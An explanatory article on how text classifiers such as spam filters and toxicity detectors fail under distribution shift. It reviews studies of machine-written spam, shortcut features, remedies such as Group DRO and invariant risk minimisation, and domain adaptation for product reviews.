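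Some date clues are harder to remove, such as mentions of a current election in spam. In the second mailbox, 26 of the 60 legitimate messages that one filter misclassified were newsletters the user had subscribed to that month. In that mailbox, replacing the examples of one class increased errors on the other, even without the obvious date clues. Adding new examples of both classes gave the best results.

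Delay is another problem, because a spam campaign that lasts a week may be over by the time enough users have reported it. Cloudflare, an internet company that also filters email, describes using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find new wording in incoming mail. It uses the results to update a smaller, faster filter without waiting for many user reports. This shortens the delay but replaces some of the users' judgements with a program's, and if the language model misclassifies a message, the filter could be trained on a wrong label.

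### Machine-written spam

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, spammers have also used language models to write their messages. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails detected between February 2022 and April 2025 by Barracuda, a security company that took part in the study. They estimated that by the end of this period, language models were writing at least about 51% of the spam. For business email compromise, a type of fraud that typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, the estimate was about 14%.

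Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote an email, so Hao and colleagues relied on dates. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, so any that a detector flags as machine-written is a false positive. The researchers calibrated three detectors on these older emails and on machine-written examples they generated themselves, then ran the detectors on later emails. All three showed a steady increase in machine-written email. The published figures come from the most precise detector.

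The figures are probably underestimates, because a detector that rarely flags human writing tends to miss some machine-written text. For example, a detector that caught 80% of machine-written emails and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 51% of a collection that was actually 63% machine-written. However, distribution shift can affect the detector just as it affects the spam filters. Its false-positive rate comes from 2022 and may have changed if people's writing has changed since then. The rate can't be checked on later mail, because none of that mail is certain to be human-written.

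The data also include only emails that Barracuda's systems caught, so the true share of machine-written spam is higher if it gets past those systems more often than other spam does. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. They are well over a year old, although Barracuda (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review was still using them in February 2026.

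Machine authorship itself is not strong evidence of spam. Mimecast, another email security company, trained a detector to estimate how much of all email, malicious or not, was machine-written, and also found an increase. If language models write 51% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, the likelihood ratio for spam given machine authorship is about 5. If they write 40% of legitimate mail, the ratio falls to 1.3.

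### Spelling errors as evidence

People have long treated bad spelling and grammar as a sign of spam. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that machine-written spam had fewer grammatical errors than human-written spam and was more formal and sophisticated, but did not differ significantly in urgency. Hao told Wang (*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, 2025) that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies. Misspellings should therefore be rarer in spam than they were, while demands for immediate payment should be about as common.

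How much evidence has been lost also depends on legitimate mail, which Barracuda left out of its comparison of machine-written and human-written attacks. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of human-written spam, 4% of machine-written spam and 10% of legitimate mail contains a spelling error.

| | Spam with an error | Legitimate mail with an error | Likelihood ratio of an error | Likelihood ratio of no errors |
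|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spam human-written | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Half of spam machine-written | 22% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| Legitimate writers use the models too | 22% | 5% | 4.4 | 0.82 |

In the second row, a spelling error is weaker evidence of spam than it used to be, and correct spelling is weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. In the third row, the ratio for an error has recovered because errors have also become rarer in legitimate mail. Errors would still help a filter less often, since fewer messages would contain one. In both cases, a filter trained in 2022 would underestimate the probability that a well-written message is spam.

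### Tests of filters on machine-written mail

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, in its default configuration. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to reword the text of spam that the filter had caught. SpamAssassin then missed 9.4% of the reworded messages that kept their original headers and 73.7% of those with only minimal headers.

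The second figure is high, but it comes from an unusual group of 137 messages. With minimal headers, SpamAssassin had missed 91% of the spam even before rewording, so the few messages it caught may have been borderline cases. The spam was also almost 20 years old. The lower figure better reflects normal use, and it suggests that headers protect a filter against changes in wording, in line with what Martins da Cruz and Cormack found about headers and bodies.

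Newer tests have mixed results. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested several classifiers on phishing emails (messages that try to trick the recipient into giving away information or money) written by ChatGPT and Meta's language model Llama. Logistic regression, one of the simpler classifiers, scored between 67% and 73%, depending on how the program prepared the text. The researchers generated about 300 emails and kept only the 88 most convincing, so these may have been harder to detect than ordinary machine-written phishing. With so few emails, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

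Language models can also do the filtering. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. That is encouraging, but 381 emails are too few to show that a filter is safe for real mail. If 200 of them were legitimate, for example, a filter that wrongly flags 1.5% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. Someone who gets 100 legitimate emails a day would lose one or two a day to that filter.

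## Why do classifiers rely on features that fail elsewhere, and can training prevent it?

Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a spam filter on new spam and old legitimate mail, and it learned to recognise recent messages instead of spam. Signs of a recent date were a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The training algorithm worked correctly, because standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, regardless of why it does.

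### What standard training rewards

Choosing the classifier f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples is known as empirical risk minimisation:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula depends only on the size of the errors, so a feature that lowers them gets weight even if its link to the label is an accident of data collection.

Suppose a company trains one spam filter on mail from two offices, which get equal amounts of mail, half of it spam. In both offices, a request for payment occurs in 75% of spam and 25% of legitimate mail, so it indicates the right class 75% of the time. A foreign time zone in the header indicates the right class 70% of the time in the first office and 90% in the second, or 80% overall. In the combined mail, the two features have likelihood ratios of 3 and 4. If they are independent within each class, the filter follows the time zone whenever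 they disagree, so its decisions always match the time zone and are right 80% of the time.

A filter that used only the payment request would be right 75% of the time, so training leads the filter to rely on the time zone instead. The company then opens an office abroad, where most legitimate mail comes from time zones the filter treats as foreign. If the time zone indicates the right class only 20% of the time there, the filter's accuracy falls to 20%, while a filter that used only the payment request would still be right 75% of the time.

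A shortcut can also keep a network from learning a better feature. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently with the shortcut, those examples have little further influence on training. With the usual logistic loss, an example's influence is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct class, so an example at 99% has a fiftieth of the influence of one at 50%. Most of the remaining influence comes from the few examples where the shortcut fails, and a large network can memorise those individually instead of learning the better feature.

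### Three origins

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

- The label produces the feature. Spammers might use bulk-mailing software that leaves a mark in the header, so the mark follows from the purpose of the message.
- The label and the feature have a common cause. In the earlier example of a company with published and private addresses, publishing an address attracts both spam and impersonal greetings.
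- The data's selection depends on both the label and the feature. This is what happened with the new spam and old legitimate mail, and a provider's filter that deletes most spam containing "prescription" has a similar effect.

A shortcut's origin helps to predict when it will fail. The mark in the header works until spammers change their software, and the greeting works until the mix of addresses changes. A link that exists only because of how the training data were selected may fail as soon as the classifier is used on other data, because the link was never present in the wider population.

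### Identity words in toxic comments

Toxic comment detection is a well-known case. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

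The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the word was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones (a likelihood ratio of about 13), and about 58% of the comments containing it were toxic. The word was therefore evidence of toxicity in that collection. On a forum where gay people talk about their lives, it might be equally common in toxic and harmless comments, in which case its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would not be evidence of toxicity.

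The imbalance varied by word. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists several possible sources of such links, including the makeup of a site's users, the prejudices of the raters and how researchers chose comments to label. The source matters because if raters wrongly marked harmless comments as toxic for mentioning gay people, the held-back test comments would contain the same mistakes, and a classifier that repeated them would score well.

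### Which feature a model picks up

Sometimes the training data give no reason to prefer one feature to another. If every passage of code in a collection has Spanish comments and every passage of prose is in English, a classifier could sort the passages by language or by the presence of code and make no mistakes either way.

In small experiments of this kind, language models trained on the passages mostly sorted them by language. It also seems possible to give each feature a single strength score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which feature the classifier will rely on. Language is a strong feature, and whether a passage contains a false claim is a weak one. But the scores also depend on the method. A simple classifier fitted to a language model's internal activations ranks the features differently from a language model retrained for the task.

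A model won't necessarily use a strong association in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten superficial patterns associated with the labels, such as a "never" in the second sentence, which often accompanies a contradiction. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten and its relative RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on an "always" or "every" in the first sentence followed by a "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with this pattern.

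How well the other features predict the training labels matters too. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted color words into news articles so that the color usually matched the article's topic, then made the colors misleading in the test articles. A classifier trained in the standard way got 81% of the test articles right when the training labels were correct, but only 31% when a quarter of those labels were wrong. The wrong labels made the articles' original content a worse predictor of the label, while the colors matched the label as often as before.

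### Remedies that use labelled groups

If engineers know which feature causes errors, they can change the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected identity words. They assumed the articles were not toxic, and a check of 1,000 examples confirmed this for 99.5%. For each word, they added enough passages to make its share of toxic examples match the share in the whole collection. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

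They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting identity words into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". The AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while on ordinary comments it hardly changed (from 0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random article passages lowered the AUC on the templates to 0.946, so the improvement did not come merely from having more data. However, the improvement was modest, and the test covered only identity words the researchers had thought to list.

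Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the objective instead of the data. It divides the training examples into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over f the maximum over groups g of [average loss of f in group g]

For the company with two offices, we could split the messages into those whose time zone indicates the right class (80%) and the rest. A filter that uses only the time zone classifies the whole first group correctly and the whole second group incorrectly. A filter that uses only the payment request is right 75% of the time in both groups, so Group DRO ranks it higher despite its lower average accuracy.

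Someone has to label the group of every training example, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Large networks add another difficulty because they can classify every training example correctly and confidently. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the objective has nearly the same value for good and bad solutions. Importance weights lose their effect in such networks for a similar reason.

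Retraining only the last layer requires fewer labels. A neural network for text usually has a large encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer that weighs those numbers to choose a class. In a 2023 paper, Kirichenko and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and retrained the final layer on a smaller set with equal numbers of examples from every group. In a set like this for the company, the time zone would predict the right class exactly half the time, so it would get no weight. The method assumes that the encoder has already learned the better features and that only the final weights are wrong.

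### Finding the shortcuts automatically

The program UNMASK tries to produce the groups without human labels. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that have a statistically significant association with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

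It then tests whether the classifier relies on each pattern. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and the program measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. The patterns that pass this test define the groups. With two labels, each pattern gives four groups, because it can be present or absent with either label.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and toxicity label. Retraining the last layer of a standardly trained BERT with UNMASK's groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%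 with hand-labelled groups. Because that figure comes from a separate study, it shows that the automatic groups are competitive with hand-labelled ones, but not that they are better.

The program found patterns for six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten words most associated with toxicity found only insults. Insults are good evidence of toxicity almost anywhere, so a search based on association alone would not have found the problem.

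On the sentence pairs, last-layer retraining lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points without making the classifier more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that changing the final weights can't remove patterns spread across three classes. A different method, which trains the main model alongside a deliberately superficial one and reweights the examples, raised BERT's accuracy on a test of misleading sentence pairs from 52.4% to 65.0%.

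UNMASK can only find patterns that fit into a short piece of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style. Its edits may also change more than the intended pattern. Even removing a real shortcut can make some predictions worse. With one training method, using UNMASK's patterns instead of the simpler word search made the classifier wrongly flag fewer harmless comments but miss more toxic ones for all eight identities.

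### Generative classifiers

Some methods need no group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a classifier in the standard way, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Those examples tend to be ones where the shortcut fails, but they also include mislabelled ones.

Li and colleagues change what the model has to predict. A standard, or discriminative, classifier estimates p(y|x) directly. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and then applies Bayes' rule. Graham's spam filter worked in roughly this way, with the simplifying assumption that words are independent. Li and colleagues instead train a language model to predict each word from the class and all the earlier words:

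log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

To classify a comment, they calculate this sum for "toxic" and for "not toxic" and choose the class with the higher total. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a few features separate the classes, but a generative one has to predict the whole text, so training keeps rewarding it for learning other features.

The generative classifier beat the alternatives on the hardest groups or on data from new places in all five benchmarks tested, four of images and one of text. The gain was largest on bird photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 32.2% to 79.4%, and ordinary accuracy also improved.

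The results for text were less favorable:

| Method on CivilComments | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier gained 8 points on the worst group but lost 11 points overall. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to make the comparison fair. An engineer would probably start with a pretrained model such as BERT, and Ravuru and Srivastava's results with BERT were better on both measures. The case for generative classifiers on text is therefore still weak.

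### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, needs training data from several environments, which are sources that share a task but differ in other ways. The company's two offices are an example. The method looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier w, applied to Φ(x), is the best possible one in every environment:

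minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so in practice researchers use a version called IRMv1. It treats w as a single number that multiplies the model's scores, fixes it at 1, and adds a penalty if changing it slightly would reduce the loss in any environment:

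minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes and the logistic loss, the derivative is the average of

score × (stated probability of spam − y)

where the score is the log odds of spam and y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. If a classifier's stated probabilities are right in every environment, the penalty is zero.

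In the two offices, a filter that uses only the time zone would give probabilities of 80% and 20%, which are right for the combined mail. But the true figures are 70% and 30% in the first office and 90% and 10% in the second. The derivative is 0.139 in one office and −0.139 in the other. For the payment request, probabilities of 75% and 25% are right in both offices. With λ = 100, the totals are:

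| Feature used | Loss, both offices | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Payment request | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

With standard training, the classifier would rely on the time zone, while with invariant risk minimization (IRM) it would rely on the payment request. IRM doesn't require anyone to specify which feature is the shortcut, but it does require data in which the shortcut's reliability varies.

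IRM has trouble with prior shift. In the "click" mailbox from the first section, prior shift lowered the share of spam among messages with "click" from 80% to 50%. No single probability is right for both populations, so IRM would penalise a good feature. Grunenwald and colleagues note this problem and kept the class proportions equal in their experiments.

### A favorable test of IRM

Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM with standard training on three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each dataset had about 87,000 to 128,000 texts. The researchers left the encoder, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, unchanged and trained only a final layer, so the two methods differed only in their objective.

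They created a shortcut of each origin for every task, making nine settings. For shortcuts produced by the label, they inserted words such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For shortcuts produced by a common cause, a hidden variable influenced both the recorded label and the inserted word.

To create a shortcut by selection, the researchers chose which texts to keep, without adding anything to them. Most romances in the training data had long descriptions, and most thrillers had short ones. In every setting, the test data reversed the shortcut. For example, all the romances had short descriptions.

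IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than standard training on data similar to the training data. On the reversed data, it was more accurate in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The table gives accuracy on the reversed data, with standard training first and IRM second.

| Origin of shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
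| Common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

A complete reversal is an extreme test, and most real populations would probably mix familiar and reversed data. For book reviews with inserted words, IRM lost 5.6 points on familiar data and gained 55.5 on reversed data. It would perform better overall if more than about 9% of the target texts resembled the reversed data. Across the nine settings, this threshold ranges from 4% to 36%.

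Two details weaken the results. The researchers chose λ by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which an engineer would not normally have, although most of the values they tried gave similar results. The figures for common causes are also inconsistent. Standard training got only 24.4% of the reversed news articles right in the main results, but 78% to 88% in the comparison of λ values, where it beat IRM at every value. The second row of the table is therefore less reliable than the other two.

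The researchers also tested less artificial shortcuts. Using a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, they trained classifiers to distinguish two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. A person's gender matched the typical one for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test data. They also labeled a quarter of the training biographies with the wrong profession, because otherwise the classifiers could have identified the profession from the rest of the text too easily to rely on gender.

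Accuracy averaged 43% with standard training and 79% with IRM across ten pairs of professions. Standard training did worse on pairs of similar professions, such as physician and nurse (28% on average), than on dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse (58%). This fits the earlier result with color words, since similar professions give the classifier less evidence other than gender.

The last shortcut was an actor's name in film reviews. In training, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. Standard training gave 87.0% accuracy when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it was misleading. IRM with λ = 100 narrowed the gap, giving 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. It also overcorrected, with the classifier recognising positive reviews more often when they contained the misleading name.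 A language model already associates famous names with other information, which may make this kind of shortcut harder to remove without side effects.

### Why other tests found no benefit

Earlier comparisons were much less encouraging. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM and other methods for handling new domains on image collections in realistic conditions, and that no method systematically beat standard training. Grunenwald and colleagues report that the WILDS team, which built a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts in images and text, also found no consistent advantage for IRM.

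Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of environments. Grunenwald and colleagues used environments that differed only in how reliable the shortcut was. When they reduced this difference to zero, IRM gave the same results as standard training. Even a small difference helped IRM, and larger ones generally helped more.

Natural environments may differ in ways unrelated to the shortcut. If the time zone had been right 80% of the time in both of the company's offices, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that select stable features, since a spurious feature can be stable across all the training domains. Useful features can also vary between environments, and IRM may then discard them.

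In 2021, Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on pairs of sentences like those in Ravuru and Srivastava's study. IRM had limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

Model size is another likely reason. A 2021 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major cases in which IRM fails, and Grunenwald and colleagues cite it for the concern that a large model can satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust. The formula for the derivative shows how this can happen. A network that has memorized the training data assigns a probability close to 1 to spam and close to 0 to legitimate mail. The difference between the assigned probability and y is then almost zero for every message, so the penalty is also almost zero, whichever features the network uses. Grunenwald and colleagues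 trained only a final layer, often with many wrong labels, so their model could not fit every example. Their experiments therefore tested the objective cleanly, but under favorable conditions.

The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. IRM can remove a shortcut when the shortcut's relationship to the label differs across training environments and the model is too small to memorise the data. But an engineer who knows enough to build such environments may also know enough to label groups and retrain the last layer. IRM is more attractive when suitable environments already exist, for example when each message's record includes the office that received it.

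### Do causal features travel better?

IRM belongs to a wider line of research which holds that predictions should rely on the causes of the label. Schölkopf and colleagues assumed that the process that turns causes into effects stays the same when the causes become more or less common. If this holds, a model that uses only causes should work in new places. If the data also include all the direct causes of the label, the model that uses all of them has the smallest worst-case loss when the features can change by any amount.

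Nastl and Hardt tested this idea on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, voting or hospital readmission. In each task, they trained models on some domains and tested them on others. They used published research to sort the features by their causal relationship to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. They called obesity "arguably causal" because it can lead to diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

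In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were at least as accurate as models that used only causes, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less from familiar to new domains when models used every feature. In all five tasks where the researchers had identified effects of the label, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. Causal methods, including IRM, did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

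Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain this. They removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in new domains. This gives the causal view little support, since the skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

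The strict selection put the causal models at a disadvantage because it kept few features, only five out of 7,491 in two hospital tasks. In seven of the 16 tasks, the resulting models did little more than predict the most common label, so the drop in their accuracy mainly measures how much the class proportions changed. But the broader selection, which kept most of the features in many tasks, didn't beat the full set either.

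Using every available feature makes sense when shifts are mild. If only the mix of inputs changes, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, which is also the argument for skipping importance weights. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may explain their results, because standard methods can get close to the best predictor on tables with a modest number of features. Dropping an informative feature then makes predictions less accurate without protecting against the shift.

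The case for causal features depends on the shift being large. Nastl and Hardt found in simulations that these features did best only under large shifts. They don't dispute the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in typical tabular data. They also cite other research suggesting that causal methods may help with two medical problems, one of which is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

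A newer result supports a milder use of causal knowledge. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new features from existing ones, using an approximate causal structure to guide which ones it builds. Under artificial shifts that kept the causal mechanism fixed, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as the strongest competing methods, which relied on correlations.

The program also kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance on US census data from other states or a later year. In two of the three census tests, one competing method's new features did worse than the original features alone. These results do not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the program uses causal structure as a guide and is not limited to known causes.

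Much text classification can't rely on causes alone. If a writer's opinion produces the words of a review, every word is an effect of the label, and a model restricted to causes would have no words to use as inputs. Model builders must then judge which effects are likely to last. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest keeping any informative feature when the target population differs only mildly from the source. This is less safe for spam, because spammers can quickly remove a header mark they don't need, though a request for payment is harder for a fraudster to leave out.

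## Can a classifier be adapted to a new domain with few or no new labels?

IRM and Group DRO are meant to produce a classifier that works on populations nobody has sampled yet. Often, though, the engineer has plenty of text from the target population but few or no labels. Fitting a classifier to such a target is called domain adaptation. A domain is a population, such as the reviews of one type of product.

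Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) used online product reviews to study the problem in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. People praise different products in different words. A good book might be "packed with fascinating info", while a good kitchen appliance is "a breeze to clean up". The researchers thought it impractical to label reviews for every type of product.

### Linking words through pivots

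A classifier trained on book reviews that never use the phrase "a breeze" has no basis for giving the phrase a weight, and importance weighting can't provide that basis. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) tried importance weighting on Amazon reviews in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* and saw no consistent improvement.

Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, had proposed a different approach, which uses unlabelled text to connect the vocabularies of the two domains. The connection runs through pivots, which are words that are common in both domains and point to the same class in both, such as "excellent" and "terrible". *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives "well-written" for books and "reliable" for electronics as examples of words that pivots can link. For reviews, the method works roughly as follows:

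1. Choose the pivots.
2. For each pivot, train a small classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs. This requires no sentiment labels, because the program can see whether the word is there.
3. Each of these classifiers gives every other word a weight. Compress the weights into a short list of numbers per word, so that words that predict the same pivots get similar numbers.
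4. Add these numbers to each review's features, and train the sentiment classifier on labelled source reviews.

Here is an invented example with two pivots, in which the compressed list is a single number, the difference between the two weights.

| Phrase | Weight for predicting "excellent" | Weight for predicting "terrible" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fascinating" (books) | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
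| "A breeze" (kitchen) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Leaking" (kitchen) | −0.4 | 0.9 | −1.3 |

Suppose the classifier learns from the labelled book reviews to multiply this difference by 0.8 and add the result to the log odds that a review is favorable. "A breeze" then adds 1.2, which multiplies the odds by 3.3, although no labelled review contained the phrase. "Leaking" divides the odds by 2.8.

The method depends on the choice of pivots, and the engineer can check how a pivot relates to the label only in the source domain. "Predictable" is a complaint about a book's plot but could be praise for an oven. If it were a pivot, the method would link the words that appear with it in kitchen reviews to the wrong class.

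Blitzer, Foster and Kakade listed words that their version of the method had learned to use without seeing them in any labelled review. After training on labelled book reviews, it gave strong positive weights to "works great" and "super easy" in kitchen reviews, and strong negative weights to "broke" and "warranty". These weights are sensible, but it also gave a negative weight to "coffeemaker" and a positive one to "dishwasher". After training on labelled kitchen reviews, it gave a negative weight to "religious" in book reviews. The last three weights may reflect which products or subjects happened to get bad reviews, and they could be wrong for another year's products.

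### How much the links recover

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira reported how much their method reduced the error due to adaptation, which is the extra error a classifier makes because its training data came from another domain. The method removed 46% of this error compared with ordinary training, and 30% compared with the 2006 version. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade mention that the earlier work also used some labelled target data, so these figures may overstate how much unlabelled reviews help on their own.

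In their tests, Blitzer, Foster and Kakade predicted star ratings for reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. These four categories give twelve pairs of source and target. The methods that learned links for new words never did worse than ordinary training, and the gain was clearest for the eight pairs with little shared vocabulary, such as books and kitchen appliances. The researchers also tried discarding words that occur only in the source, in case they misled the classifier, but this never helped.

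Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the separate pivot predictors with one neural network. The network compresses all the other words in a review into a short list of numbers and predicts the pivots from it. It can also start from word embeddings, which represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about one pivot carries over to related ones. Averaged over twelve pairs of product types, accuracy was 73.1% without adaptation, 74.3% with structural correspondence learning and 78.1% with the neural version.

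These gains look small beside the 46% in the 2007 paper, partly because they are measured in points of accuracy, while the 46% is a share of the loss from changing domains. If a classifier trained on labelled target reviews would reach 83%, for example, that loss is about ten points, of which the older method recovers about an eighth and the neural method about half. An eighth is still much less than 46%, and the 2007 paper's use of target labels probably explains only part of the difference. The benefit seems to depend a lot on how researchers choose the pivots and set up the comparison.

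### A limit on the target error

It would be useful to know in advance whether a source-trained classifier can work on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on its error:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is any classifier of the type the engineer is using, such as a linear one, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and target domains. The engineer can estimate the source error from held-out source data.

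The second term measures how differently the two populations are distributed, as far as this type of classifier can tell. Take any two classifiers h and h′ of the type, and compare how often they disagree in each population. Half the divergence is the largest possible gap:

½ d(S, T) = maximum over h and h′ of |share of source inputs on which they disagree − share of target inputs on which they disagree|

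This can be estimated from unlabelled examples. The full theorem includes a further term for the estimation error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of this type can achieve on the two domains:

λ = minimum over h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

To prove the limit, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. By the definition of the divergence, that share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree plus ½ d(S, T). They disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so the share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the limit.

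The example of the company with published (type A) and private (type B) email accounts shows how the terms interact. Suppose the company has labelled mail only from type A accounts. Of that mail, 90% is spam, so the company trains a filter that marks everything as spam. Only 10% of mail in type B accounts is spam.

| Features available | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Limit on target error |
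|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting only | 10% | 62% | 54% | 126% |
| Greeting and account type | 10% | 100% | 20% | 130% |

The actual target error is 90%. A limit above 100% doesn't constrain the error, but its terms are still informative. Hiding the account type makes the two populations look more alike, which lowers the divergence from 100% to 62%. It also removes a feature that a good joint filter would need, which raises λ from 20% to 54%.

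### Why λ can't be checked without target labels

Calculating λ requires target labels, because λ includes the target error of the best joint classifier. Suppose two users get identical mail, 10% of it a certain newsletter that one user considers spam and the other doesn't. The divergence is zero, because the users' unlabelled mail is the same. But any filter that treats the newsletter consistently is wrong about it for one of the users, so λ is at least 10%.

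Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews, they assume λ is small enough to ignore, because a classifier that gives positive weights to all positive words and negative weights to all negative words should work for any product.

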